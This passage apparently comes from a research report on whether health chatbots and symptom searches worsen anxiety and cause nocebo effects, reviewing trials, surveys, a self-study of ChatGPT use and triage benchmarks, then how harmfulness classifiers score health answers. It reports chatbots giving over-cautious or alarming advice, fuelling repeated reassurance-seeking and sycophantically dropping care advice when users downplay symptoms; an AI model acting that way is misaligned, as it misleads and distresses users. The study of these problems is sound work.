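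The experiments also made different comparisons. Symptoms of hyperventilation fade quickly once a person breathes normally, so the students who waited probably felt better as theirs wore off. Searching may have kept the others from calming down without frightening them further. Another group that spent the same time thinking or writing about their symptoms would have shown whether the search results mattered or only the attention to symptoms. Everyone in Levine and Mehrotra's experiment searched, though an imagined illness is less likely to fade in 12 minutes.

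In the larger study, 85% of participants kept the diagnosis they had started with. Someone who begins with "probably a virus" and looks for pages that agree has little reason to become more frightened. Participants were also searching because a survey company had asked them to find the right answer, which is quite different from searching at night out of fear.

An average can also stay the same while individuals change in opposite directions. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* describes a 2016 study by Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues, in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. In a hypothetical group of five, if one person became 0.4 points more anxious and the other four each became 0.1 points less anxious, the average would not change.

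In *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching*, Martin, Quaye and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 300 patients in an emergency department waiting room, all with new but not very urgent symptoms, to search with Google's health features, search with those features switched off, or not search. Levine and Mehrotra cite this trial as evidence that searching did not increase anxiety. *eHealth literacy in emergency care*, a recent review, appears to describe the same trial, but reports that anxiety was lower in patients who did not search or who had the health features. Both summaries could be right if only the plain version of Google made people more anxious and the increase was too small to show up across everyone who searched. In that case, anxiety would depend on what people find as well as whether they search. Some of the researchers worked at Google, and the second account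 is favorable to Google's health features.

Survey results are equally mixed. According to *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions*, 38.5% of 515 Microsoft employees said that online health information had made them anxious at some point, and 50.3% said that looking up symptoms had made them less anxious. In a survey of patients waiting to see a gastroenterologist, 21% of those who had looked up their symptoms had become more anxious and only 2% less anxious, but the survey might have missed people who were fully reassured by what they read and cancelled their appointments.

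The experiment with the students is the better guide for people who are already worried about a symptom, even though it was small and covered one brief episode. It is evidence that searching can cause distress, which is a form of iatrogenic harm. Its main findings concern distress and the wish to see a doctor, so they don't establish that searching worsens symptoms through a nocebo effect.

### Why reassurance can keep worry going

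Reassurance often helps when an answer has frightened someone. Good reassurance gives people an explanation they can use the next time they hurt. For example, pain education made back pain patients in Sydney more confident that nothing serious was wrong.

In reassurance-seeking, the person already has an explanation but asks again. Suppose a man with a pounding heart rates his fear at 8 out of 10. He asks whether he is having a heart attack, gets a calm answer, and his fear drops to 3. An hour later he remembers a twinge in his arm that he didn't mention, and his fear rises to 7. Because asking brought quick relief, he is likely to ask again, and sooner. He also never learns that his fear would have fallen without an answer. *Whatever Your Chatbot Is Saying, It Isn't Therapy* (Saini and Bailen, 2026) describes this pattern in people who repeatedly ask a chatbot the same health question. Saini,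 a psychiatrist, and Bailen, a psychologist, think it can leave people feeling more stuck over time.

Therapists recognise the pattern from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which a person has intrusive fears and performs compulsions to relieve them. Someone afraid of a fire checks the stove, feels better, then doubts the memory of checking and checks again. Repeated checking tends to make people less sure that the danger has passed, according to research that Pan and colleagues cite. In health anxiety, asking for reassurance can take the place of checking the stove. Treatment therefore teaches patients to tolerate some uncertainty and resist the urge to ask. This can seem unkind to a relative who could quickly end the distress by saying "you're fine".

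Part of the difficulty is that nobody can honestly offer the certainty the person wants. In the invented case of back pain, one person in a hundred has a serious cause, and no truthful answer can reduce that risk to zero. Most people can tolerate that uncertainty. Apostol and colleagues surveyed 96 Romanian adults and found more cyberchondria in those who had trouble tolerating uncertainty, apparently in large part because they also brooded more. The link between brooding and cyberchondria was stronger in people who had recently had an acute medical problem. These are correlations from a single questionnaire, and the study's sample-size calculation had called for at least 166 participants.

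Repeated reassurance might also make symptoms worse. Dentists and nurses ask "Are you OK?" many times a day. *The "Are You OK?" Paradox*, the review of communication in health care, suggests that asking this repeatedly can imply that something might be wrong, direct the patient's attention to bodily sensations and make the patient feel less in control. If the sensations then feel stronger, a kindly meant question has caused a nocebo effect.

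Repeated checking and reassurance could plausibly cause harm, but the evidence is limited. The review covers 111 studies without a formal assessment of their quality. Most of the studies concern adults, and many are laboratory experiments on pain, although the review focuses mainly on dentistry and the care of children. It describes reassurance as potentially harmful under certain conditions but gives no estimate of how often harm occurs. A chatbot that ends every reply with "How does your chest feel now?" could have the same effect as a nurse who keeps checking, but this is an inference from a different setting.

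People with health anxiety also have heart attacks, so a new or changed symptom deserves a new answer, and not every repeated question should be treated as a compulsion. Pan's psychiatrist similarly said that doctors would need to consider a person's age, existing illnesses and risk of heart disease before recommending that they rely on a chatbot as Pan did.

### What a chatbot changes

Search engines were already free and available all night, but a chatbot makes repeated asking even easier. It replies in seconds with a finished answer, so a worried person doesn't have to read several websites and decide which to trust. It also answers the same question as many times as the person asks. One of Pan's friends or relatives told him that even after years of comforting him, they could still worry about him and sleep badly for days. In later years he called the people close to him less often, partly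 to spare them. That was a relief for everyone, but their tiredness and worry may also have limited how often he asked for reassurance.

Chatbots can also tailor their answers to the user. A reader can dismiss a web page about brain tumours because it was written for everybody, but it is harder to dismiss an answer that takes account of her age, her medicines and what she said yesterday. This can make both reassurance and alarm more convincing. In Sage Lazzaro's article *The ChatGPT Symptom Spiral* (The Atlantic, April 2026), Lisa Levine, a psychologist who treats health anxiety and OCD, says that immediate and personalised answers are "even more reinforcing than Googling".

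A conversation with a chatbot can also go on indefinitely, unlike a list of search results. Lazzaro told ChatGPT to limit how much she could ask about her health, then described an invented pain in her side. It acknowledged the limit but kept answering, and let her raise the same worry again an hour later and on the following days. In one exchange, every reply ended by inviting her to continue, for example by offering a checklist of things to monitor. This was one reporter's informal test of one product, and chatbots change often.

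*Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* (Aadam, Daahiye and colleagues, 2026) also notes that an LLM's answers vary. This variation could prolong the conversation further. A person who asks five times and gets four calm answers and one that mentions cancer will probably remember the one that mentions cancer, and has a new reason to ask again.

Chatbots may cause less cyberchondria than search engines do, at least in some people. A chatbot can detect that somebody has asked the same thing five times in a conversation and tell them so, which a list of links cannot do. It can also weigh a symptom against the rest of what a person has told it, while someone who types "headache" into a search engine has to judge alone whether the page on brain tumours is relevant.

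### Three years of panic attacks with ChatGPT

The most detailed record of this kind of use comes from Pan himself, a researcher in his twenties who studies how people use computers. He and his colleagues analysed his use of ChatGPT from May 2023 to July 2026. His archive held 87 conversations about panic and related health worries. He reconstructed 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms and had used ChatGPT in 31 of them. He also sorted 792 of its replies by their main purpose. The most common purpose was to explain a symptom (207 replies). Others included checking whether he needed outside help (155), reassuring him (114) and interrupting his checking (97).

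In one episode, Pan felt dizzy, measured his blood pressure at 150/90 and feared he might die suddenly. ChatGPT replied that this reading alone was not an emergency. He measured again, got nearly 160 and asked whether a blood vessel could burst. ChatGPT then asked why he was still measuring. Half an hour later, he reported that the reading was "finally" 125/79. ChatGPT pointed to the word "finally", said he had been waiting for a normal number before he let himself feel safe, and asked him to stop. Pan then disclosed that he had taken more than 30 measurements in half an hour. The attack eventually passed without medication, but his records don't show whether he stopped measuring.

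Other replies gave him more to check. During an attack in 2024, he took a sedative his doctor had prescribed for such occasions and told ChatGPT, which listed the drug's serious reactions and warning signs. His panic had begun to ease, but now he worried that the medicine would harm him, and he had new bodily signs to watch for. In January 2026, ChatGPT told him he could stop monitoring his blood pressure if it stayed within a certain range for two or three days. He immediately asked whether it was stable now. ChatGPT said it was and gave him another set of criteria.

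Some explanations had a lasting benefit. After learning that rapid breathing can make hands and feet go numb, Pan gradually became less afraid of the numbness, and he doesn't recall it troubling him after autumn 2025. Breathing into a paper bag also came up in that conversation, though current first-aid guidance advises against it. He felt less caught in the cycle of searching for illnesses than when he relied on search engines. His full panic attacks became much less frequent over the three years, though he took the sedative in 25 of the 43 episodes and sought emergency care in two.

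Nobody can say how much of this improvement was due to ChatGPT, and Pan and colleagues don't claim to. Pan was also seeing a psychiatrist and a counsellor and taking an antidepressant for most of the period, and OpenAI repeatedly changed the product. He chose the conversations, coded the replies and translated them, and his co-authors never inspected the private records. He also knows far more about panic and chatbots than most users. The study is still useful because it follows what happened after ChatGPT answered. It shows that the same chatbot can interrupt a person's checking on one day and prompt it on another.

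### What therapists report

Lazzaro's article describes a much worse outcome. George Mallon, a 46-year-old man in Liverpool, learned from a routine blood test that he might have blood cancer. He estimates that he spent over 100 hours talking to ChatGPT in ten days. Further tests ruled out cancer, but he kept asking ChatGPT about every sensation in his body for months. He also saw several specialists and had MRI scans of his head, neck and spine. He stopped after getting help from a mental-health coach and starting anxiety medication, then briefly relapsed. Mallon blames both the cancer scare and ChatGPT. A false alarm about cancer can cause lasting anxiety without a chatbot, so his case cannot show how he would have fared if he had used a search engine instead, or nothing at all.

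Lazzaro also interviewed four therapists who treat health anxiety, one of them her own. All four had clients who used chatbots for reassurance, and all were worried about it. For some of Levine's clients, talking to a chatbot had become a new compulsion. Therapists are well placed to recognise a compulsion, but they mostly see people who are in trouble, not people who asked a chatbot about a mole, felt better and forgot about it.

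In the online groups that Lazzaro follows, some people with health anxiety say that chatbots have made them worse, and others say that chatbots have helped enormously. The psychologists she spoke to worry most about the people who feel helped, because relief maintains a compulsion. They may well be right, but if complaints and praise both count as signs of harm, users' accounts cannot show whether chatbots are harmful. Researchers would need to find out whether people who feel calmer after a conversation ask for reassurance more or less often a month later.

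*Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports on a larger survey, a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists. Seven in ten were somewhat or very concerned about clients using AI for mental health support. The poll asked about such support in general and measured practitioners' concerns, not client outcomes.

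### Whether chatbots cause cyberchondria

Researchers have not established that chatbots cause cyberchondria. Aadam and colleagues concluded this in late October 2026, and no experiment published since appears to have changed it. They suggest, as a plausible hypothesis, that quick, confident and sometimes contradictory answers could keep anxious people searching.

The web search experiments make the hypothesis more credible but do not confirm it, since chatbots might do better or worse than Google. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people to work through imagined medical cases with either an LLM or a source of their own choice. It measured whether they identified the condition and chose the right course of action, but anxiety was not a main outcome. Like the 5,000 Americans who searched on behalf of an imaginary relative, these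 participants had no symptoms of their own to worry about.

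## What chatbots say about symptoms, and whether it can produce nocebo effects

The alarming answer, if it came from a real chatbot, would cause a nocebo effect in the woman with the sore back only if she believed it, the belief changed what she expected to feel, and that expectation made her back hurt more. The same argument applies to chatbot users in general if chatbots give threatening or over-cautious answers often enough to matter.

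Each step has some support, but from different kinds of research. Most tests of chatbots' answers involve no patients. Surveys measure whether people trust the answers, and the experiments that measure pain use warnings from human researchers. No published experiment appears to have given people with symptoms differently worded chatbot answers and then measured their symptoms.

### How often chatbots give alarming answers

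The most direct test of over-caution is a small study, *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025). In August 2025, the researchers put 21 health questions to the web versions of ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen, a Chinese model. Two of the researchers, who have or once had OCD, based the questions on their own worries, some real and some hypothetical. In one question, the user asks about rabies because a dog passed close by on the road and they aren't sure whether it touched them. The questions did not mention a diagnosis of anxiety or OCD, because many users would not disclose one.

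One researcher then read the answers in shuffled order, without the models' names, and gave each answer one or more of 11 tags. One tag marked answers that recommended a medical visit over a minimal concern. Another marked answers that told users to watch for symptoms of something very unlikely, which, according to the tag's definition, could heighten anxiety or create nocebo effects.

| What the answer did | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ChatGPT-5 | Qwen |
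|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended a needless medical visit | 52% | 19% | 0% |
| Told the user to monitor symptoms | 24% | 14% | 14% |
| Emphasised worst-case outcomes | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Acknowledged that the risk was low | 62% | 95% | 100% |
| Reassured the user directly | 24% | 52% | 57% |

Gemini told the person who had met the dog to treat any skin exposed to saliva and contact medical authorities right away, although the question did not mention saliva. ChatGPT and Qwen said the risk was very low. When asked about catching a rare brain infection from shower water, Gemini called the risk "extremely low" but told the user to watch for symptoms and seek immediate attention if any appeared.

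These percentages are rough. Gemini's 52% is 11 of 21 answers, with a confidence interval of about 33% to 72%. When a second person tagged ten of the answers, average agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.53 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement). For symptom monitoring, the tag most relevant to nocebo effects, kappa was 0.09. Agreement on needless visits was perfect, but only one of the ten answers had that tag. No doctor judged which visits were needless. The researchers also did not test for too little caution, so a chatbot that never sent anyone to a doctor would have done well.

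An accurate answer can also alarm people by leaving things out. In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, two services that search the web and summarise what they find. They asked both about the complications of 28 medical procedures, such as breast biopsies. The answers typically listed complications, but only 4% of Google's and 5% of Perplexity's gave any figures on how often these happen. Only 6% and 10%, respectively, mentioned the procedure's benefits, even when their source pages emphasised them.

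The questions were about complications, so a list was a reasonable response. But someone facing a biopsy also wants to know how likely each complication is, and a doctor would probably tell them without being asked.

Back pain has attracted more research. Tu, French and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Low Back Pain*, found 31 studies published up to July 2025, nearly all of them on versions of ChatGPT. The studies mainly scored whether answers were accurate, followed guidelines and were easy to read. None examined users' experience or whether the answers helped patients. One study noted that misleading terms such as "tumour" might make patients more anxious, but the review mentions no test of this.

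*ChatGPT and low back pain* (Basharat, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows how such scoring works. Three clinicians graded GPT-4.5's answers to 25 questions, including whether a serious condition could be causing the pain. The answers averaged 2.81 out of 3, and most errors were omissions. On this scale, the alarming answer about the woman's back would probably get full marks. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to write for a fourth-grader, it gave a calm answer, suggesting a muscle strain, poor posture or a small joint problem, though answers at this level were more often wrong or incomplete.

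Studies of whole conversations better show how an answer might feel to the person reading it. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 conversations from the trial in which members of the public worked through imagined medical cases with LLMs. Two experts rated them with a tool that medical schools use to assess how applicants deal with patients. The models were almost always polite, but they sometimes named frightening diagnoses without acknowledging how the user might feel. One participant, playing a 26-year-old new mother, said she was exhausted and got breathless after minor activity. The chatbot replied that these are common symptoms of angina or a heart attack. It mentioned anaemia, a much more likely cause in a new mother, only in a later answer.

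The researchers picked the longest conversations, which may have gone worse than most, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old. These studies show that chatbots sometimes give answers more alarming than the facts warrant, but the studies are too small and varied to show how often this happens.

### What newer models do

Larger tests of newer models mostly measure triage, the decision about what kind of care a person needs and how soon. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on 269 patient messages reconstructed from real consultations and medical questions. Another LLM classified each reply as asking for more information or recommending self-care, an ordinary appointment or urgent care. The table shows results for four of the models when they received only the patient's words.

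| Model | Recommended professional care too readily | Failed to recommend professional care that was needed | Recommended urgent care wrongly | Missed a need for urgent care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43% | 23% | 18% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34% | 29% | 10% | 20% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 64% | 7% | 20% | 6% |
| Gemini Pro | 7% | 79% | 3% | 45% |

The first column measures more than over-caution. In 74 of the 123 messages it covers, the right response was to ask a question first, so many of these errors were recommendations made too early, and some of the patients may have needed a doctor.

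Hua and colleagues also print an answer that ChatGPT-5.5 gave in May 2026 to a user who wrote only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. It first told the user to sit or lie down and not to drive. It then said to call 911 or get emergency care if the dizziness was new or severe, or came with any of a dozen other signs, because these can signal a stroke or heart problems. It mentioned low blood sugar, dehydration, poor sleep and standing up too quickly only after that, and ended with the questions that would have helped to tell these causes apart.

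This is the same order as in the alarming answer about back pain, and it makes sense because a person who is having a stroke may not read to the end. But most dizzy people are not having a stroke, and the word "new" applies to almost anyone who has just become dizzy. A frightened reader could also check for each sign, and fear itself can cause some of them, such as a fast heartbeat.

Other tests have produced widely different results on how cautious current chatbots are. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health product on cases written by clinicians. According to Hua and colleagues, the product recommended too much care in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home, and too little in 51.6% of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage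 failure* (2026) argues that such failure rates depend partly on how researchers set up the test.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) found much less over-caution in answers to questions about breathing and lung problems. ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 each gave 150 answers, recommending too much care in 5% to 7% of them and too little in 5% to 13%. A third of the answers were about high-risk cases, where there is little room to be over-cautious. This may explain part of the difference from the ChatGPT Health result.

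Triage advice is also an imperfect measure of how alarming an answer is. A referral such as "See your doctor next week if this hasn't eased" would frighten few people. These tests would count an answer as self-care if it recommended rest at home, even if it first discussed tumours for three paragraphs, which could frighten many readers. Nobody seems to have scored current models' answers for how threatening they are to read.

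### Why a chatbot might be too cautious

Chatbots are over-cautious partly because a missed emergency is much worse than a needless appointment. Guo and colleagues compare a chatbot to a medical test that cannot fully separate sick people from healthy ones, so catching more of the sick means raising more false alarms. If ten of 1,000 people with back pain have a serious cause, a cautious chatbot might send 200 of the 1,000 to hospital, including nine of the ten. A less cautious one might send 50, including seven. The cautious chatbot finds two more serious cases but sends 148 more people to hospital needlessly. Many developers would accept that tradeoff, but people disagree about whether they should. A chatbot that was better at distinguishing serious cases from the rest could find the same nine with fewer false alarms.

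Training for safety may push answers in the same direction, because raters can see when an answer omits a warning sign but can't see a reader's distress. Hua and colleagues found some indirect support for this when they added a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. With the instruction, nine of the 11 models became more likely to recommend professional care too readily. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 43% to 57%, while its rate of missing needed care fell from 23% to 6%. The instruction asked for three things, so the word "safe" may not have caused the change.

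*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,192 exchanges between patients and a chatbot at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. The chatbot added a caution 70% of the time when it discussed ordinary medicines and 88% of the time when it discussed antibiotics. The cautions covered side effects, unsafe combinations and the dangers of self-medication. But when it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 95% of the time.

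The researchers then gave the patients' opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All six recommended tests without caution in at least 92% of mentions, but did so for medicines in only 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to legal risk. A company could be sued if its chatbot recommends a drug that harms someone, whereas patients and health systems pay for an unnecessary test. The researchers point out that OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one aim of its models' behaviour.

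That motive is plausible, but the researchers infer it from the pattern of answers. Medical evidence could also explain the caution, since drugs have more side effects than most tests and caution about antibiotics is good medicine. The researchers reply that caution based purely on medical evidence should not vary so much between developers, but the variation could also come from differences in the models' training text.

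These cautions reach people who did not ask for them. Patients mentioned medicines in 11% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 59% of its replies. Some of those patients will have read about a side effect before a doctor had prescribed the drug.

The web pages a chatbot draws on can bias its answers too. When Wong and colleagues asked why a procedure is dangerous and then why it is safe, the two answers cited mostly different pages. On average, 16% of the pages Google cited for either question appeared in both answers, compared with 31% for Perplexity. A frightened person is more likely to ask why a procedure is dangerous, and so to get an answer based on frightening pages.

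LLMs also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of a question affects a model's answer when the evidence stays the same. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and 6,614 pairs of questions, such as whether a treatment is safe and whether it is dangerous. Another LLM judged whether the two answers drew the same conclusion from the trials.

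The answers agreed 72.0% of the time when one question was positive and the other negative, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the same positive question twice. Framing therefore added about four percentage points of disagreement to the 24 points that arose without any change of wording. In four-turn conversations, where the simulated user kept pressing the same view, the gap grew to almost eight points. These questions were about treatments and had no emotional tone, so a message from someone in a panic might have a larger effect. On this evidence, though, an alarming answer to an anxious user may be due more to chance than to the phrasing of the question.

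Chatbots that agree with users can also reassure them too much. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots in simulated conversations where the user played down symptoms without adding any medical information. Chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a medical model, tended to withdraw their advice to seek care. In a version for Kenya, the advice initially stayed in place in only two of nine such scenarios, but it did so in all nine after revisions. Sycophancy may therefore alarm people who are already frightened and reassure people who ought to be worried.

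### Whether people believe the answers

*Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning* (Blease, 2025) cites a 2024 KFF survey in which 56% of American adults doubted that chatbots' health information was accurate. In the same survey, 51% of Black adults, 44% of Hispanic adults and 29% of White adults said they trusted advice from AI. The survey predates much of the growth in chatbot use and included people who had never asked a chatbot about their health.

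People's behaviour is better evidence than their statements. Chen and colleagues cite research in which a large majority of users followed personal advice from chatbots, even when the stakes were high. Their own randomised experiment covered 11,666 hospital visits. For about half of the visits, patients who had booked online received a link to the chatbot, on average a day before the appointment. They used it before 17% of those visits.

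Offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and increased the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Both changes match the direction of the chatbot's advice. Among patients who used it, the estimated changes were about 27 and 16 points, respectively. The changes were also larger among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere, which suggests that patients repeated the advice to their doctors.

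This is strong evidence that a chatbot's cautions can influence medical care, but weaker evidence that patients believe them, because a patient might mention the chatbot's advice just to hear what the doctor thinks of it. The researchers also did not measure symptoms. Patients with access to the chatbot were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. This could mean that they felt better or that they felt less need for a doctor, but it could also be due to chance, since the difference was only marginally significant.

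Blease theorizes that people might respond to a chatbot as they do to a clinician because it seems competent and warm. Patients may take its quick, fluent and confident replies as a sign of competence, and its messages often sound warm. In one blinded comparison, doctors rated ChatGPT's replies to patients on a social media site as far more empathetic than human doctors' replies. Competence and warmth in a clinician strengthen placebo effects, so a chatbot that appears to have both might strengthen them too.

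Blease mainly describes how distrust could lead to nocebo effects. Users who notice an error, fear that there is one, or find the chatbot's friendliness false may become anxious. Apparent competence might have a more direct effect by making warnings more convincing, as the Essen experiment suggested for human experimenters. The effect of warmth is harder to predict, because a kind tone might soften a warning or make the reader take it more seriously.

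Knowing that the writer is a machine may weaken any such effects. Blease cites a study in which messages written by AI made people feel more understood than messages written by humans, until they learned where the messages came from. When the researchers labelled both kinds correctly, people rated them almost the same. Nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT knows it is a machine, so results from people who did not know may not apply to them. Blease says direct evidence for placebo and nocebo effects from these tools is still lacking.

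Users can also check one source against another. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, asked 25 patients in China to keep a four-week diary of their use of LLMs for health. Some compared the chatbot's answers with their doctor's, and some asked several chatbots the same question. One patient felt dizzy after surgery, and the chatbot listed many possible causes, including anaemia. She could not tell whether any applied to her. Her doctor said the dizziness came from weakness after the operation and a drop in blood pressure on standing, and told her to sit for three minutes before getting up.

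Hua and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night. At those hours, many people will have only the chatbot's answer until they can reach a doctor in the morning.

### From belief to symptoms

A person can believe an alarming answer without expecting to feel worse. A woman who reads that she may have a tumour expects bad news, but not necessarily more back pain tonight. The sentence in the alarming answer that predicts pain on movement is far less frightening, but it suggests more directly that she will feel worse. So do "this often gets worse before it gets better" and "you may notice tingling in your legs". Tests that count needless referrals miss these sentences, and no study appears to have counted how often chatbots write them.

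No one has measured whether reading a chatbot's answer changes what people expect to feel. The closest evidence comes from the experiment with imagined back pain, in which the diagnostic label changed how well people expected to recover. The same words would probably have some effect if they came from a chatbot, but the effect could be smaller. People may also find it easier to reinterpret imagined back pain than real back pain.

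The claim that expectation can worsen symptoms is the best-supported part of the argument. Many laboratory experiments have tested it, and a few used only a short verbal warning, as a chatbot would. But changing what people believe does not always change what they feel, as the dummy cream experiment and the Sydney trial of pain education showed.

Chatbots could also worsen symptoms without changing expectations, by drawing attention to the body. For example, advice to check for numbness every hour could keep a person's attention on their legs. This is plausible but untested in chatbot users.

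Even if every step sometimes happens, the final effect could be rare. Suppose that 20% of answers about symptoms are alarming, half of the people who get one believe it, half of those come to expect worse symptoms, and a fifth of those then feel worse. The result is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, or one person in a hundred. If each share were half as large, it would be one in 1,600. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well enough to tell which result is closer to the truth.

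The calculation treats all users alike, which probably hides who would be harmed. A person with health anxiety may ask in a way that draws a more alarming answer, believe it more readily, pay closer attention to the symptom and ask again an hour later. Each step makes the next more likely. The average risk could therefore be tiny even if a small group often has nocebo effects. That would fit the earlier finding that people with chronic pain who worry about illness have stronger nocebo effects.

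### People who feel calmer afterwards

But much of the available evidence suggests that chatbots calm worried people. Even in a test that Guo and colleagues designed to expose over-caution, ChatGPT-5 and Qwen acknowledged in nearly every answer that the risk was low. One question came from a user with chest pain that doctors had assessed as harmless more than 20 times. ChatGPT answered much as a good doctor might, saying that an emergency was unlikely and advising against going to the emergency room. It also suggested ways to manage anxiety, recommended long-term care with a cardiologist and a therapist, and explained what to do if the pain became severe or changed.

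The diaries that Cao and colleagues collected are the best record of how patients feel after such answers. The 25 participants made 587 entries, more than half of which mentioned emotional support from an LLM. One woman was anxious because she often felt dizzy. Her chatbot suggested low blood pressure as the cause and explained why it happens, how to relieve it and when to seek care, and she felt reassured. Another was nervous on the day of an operation under general anaesthetic. She asked about the preparations, the risks and the recovery, and felt much more at ease after the answers, even though they included the risks.

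Only a few participants wrote that a chatbot had made them more anxious, usually because it listed so many possibilities. One entry comes close to describing a nocebo effect. A woman with chronic stomach trouble, already feeling unwell and impatient, got a rambling answer and wrote that she felt even worse afterwards. She may have meant her mood, her stomach or both, and she might have felt worse that day anyway.

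These patients are not typical chatbot users. They were 25 years old on average, 21 of them were women, and all had used LLMs for health before they joined, so people whom a chatbot had frightened off were unlikely to take part. The researchers paid them for each day on which they reported consulting an LLM or a clinician, which could have encouraged use. The study had no comparison group, and nobody rated the patients' symptoms before and after a conversation. Relief is also hard to interpret in people who repeatedly seek reassurance.

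Still, if chatbots frequently made symptoms much worse, a month of diaries from 25 patients should have contained more complaints of this. The study makes large and common nocebo effects unlikely in similar patients, but it could easily have missed effects that were small or rare, or that patients blamed on their illness.

One participant's diary entries show why it can be hard to say whether an alarming answer did harm. A 21-year-old woman with a perforated eardrum asked the chatbot about her ear and learned that an infection there could affect the cranial nerves. In one entry, she complained that the chatbot had made her condition sound very serious. In another, she wrote that the same warning had made her decide to go to hospital at once to have her ear examined.

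## Why harmfulness classifiers miss this kind of harm

Many AI developers screen what their chatbots write with the help of a harmfulness classifier, a model that reads a prompt or an answer and predicts whether it falls into a forbidden or dangerous category. The published rules for three widely used systems suggest that these systems would not distinguish the alarming answer about back pain from the calm one, but no published study appears to have tested them on language that could cause nocebo effects.

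### How a classifier reaches a verdict

Developers of harmfulness classifiers first list and define hazards, such as violent crime and self-harm. People or other models then label example texts by whether they break a rule, and the developers train a model to predict those labels. The classifier gives each new text a score, and the developers pick a threshold above which a text counts as unsafe. A lower threshold catches more rule-breaking texts but also flags more harmless ones.

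Llama Guard, a family of classifiers from Meta, is built on a language model. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a developer gives it a list of hazards and a conversation, and instructs it to assess only the last message. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", with codes for any categories the message violates. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that the probability of the output beginning with "unsafe" can be used as a score. If the threshold is 0.5, a message that scores 0.03 passes.

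OpenAI's moderation model gives a separate score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories. OpenAI defines the score as the model's confidence that the text contains content in that category. A score of 0.9 for violence therefore means that the text very probably depicts violence, but it does not measure whether anyone will get hurt. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports how well the scores match the labels in each category, from 0.95 for sexual content to only 0.64 for threatening harassment, where 1 is perfect. Even perfect results in all 13 categories would not reveal harms outside them.

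MLCommons, which develops benchmarks for AI systems, uses classifiers to grade chatbots. Its AILuminate benchmark sends a chatbot 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, and several models evaluate the answers together. *AILuminate* (2025) sets out the rules for version 1.0.

### Where health appears on the lists

Most of the hazards on all three lists are crimes, weapons, hatred, sexual content and the like. Only a few entries concern health.

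| System | Entries related to health | What breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Specialised advice | Giving specialised medical advice |
| | Self-harm | Encouraging, enabling or excusing suicide, self-injury or disordered eating |
| AILuminate 1.0 | Specialised advice | Giving medical advice without a disclaimer, or calling something dangerous categorically safe |
| | Suicide and self-harm | Encouraging, enabling or endorsing suicide, self-injury or disordered eating |
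| OpenAI's moderation model | Self-harm (three categories) | Promoting or depicting self-harm, stating an intention to do it, or giving instructions for it |

Llama Guard's list resembles AILuminate's because Meta based it on the MLCommons list. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* confirms that Llama Guard 4's list is still based on it. None of the lists has an entry for exaggerating a danger, leaving out how rare it is, predicting symptoms a person doesn't have or recommending an unnecessary scan.

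To satisfy the AILuminate rule on medical advice, a chatbot only has to suggest seeing a professional, warn that its answer may be inaccurate or mention that something carries a risk, anywhere in the answer. Annotators are instructed to ignore whether the advice appears to be true, so sound advice without a disclaimer would fail. An answer that recommended replacing table salt with sodium bromide could pass if it ended with "check with your doctor first".

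These choices make sense for the systems' main purpose. Annotators can check for a disclaimer much more consistently than they can judge medical content, and a filter that blocks instructions for making nerve gas is useful even if it misses a pessimistic answer about back pain. *AILuminate* states that its list of hazardous content "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". A good grade is not evidence that a chatbot's health answers harm nobody.

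*Don't be my Doctor! Recognizing Healthcare Advice in Large Language Models* introduces HeAL, a benchmark that measures how well models recognise health advice. Both back-pain answers are health advice, so a model that did perfectly on HeAL would give them the same label.

### The two back-pain answers under these rules

OpenAI's list has no category for medical advice, so both answers should pass. The nearest match is the violence category, which covers content that depicts physical injury, because the alarming answer mentions a fracture. A classifier that flagged the answer for mentioning a fracture would also flag a reassuring answer about a broken wrist.

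Both answers contain medical advice under the AILuminate rules, and both tell the woman which two signs need emergency care. An annotator could reasonably count this as a suggestion to consult a professional and pass both answers. An annotator who wanted a more general disclaimer would fail both, and adding the same sentence to each would make them pass.

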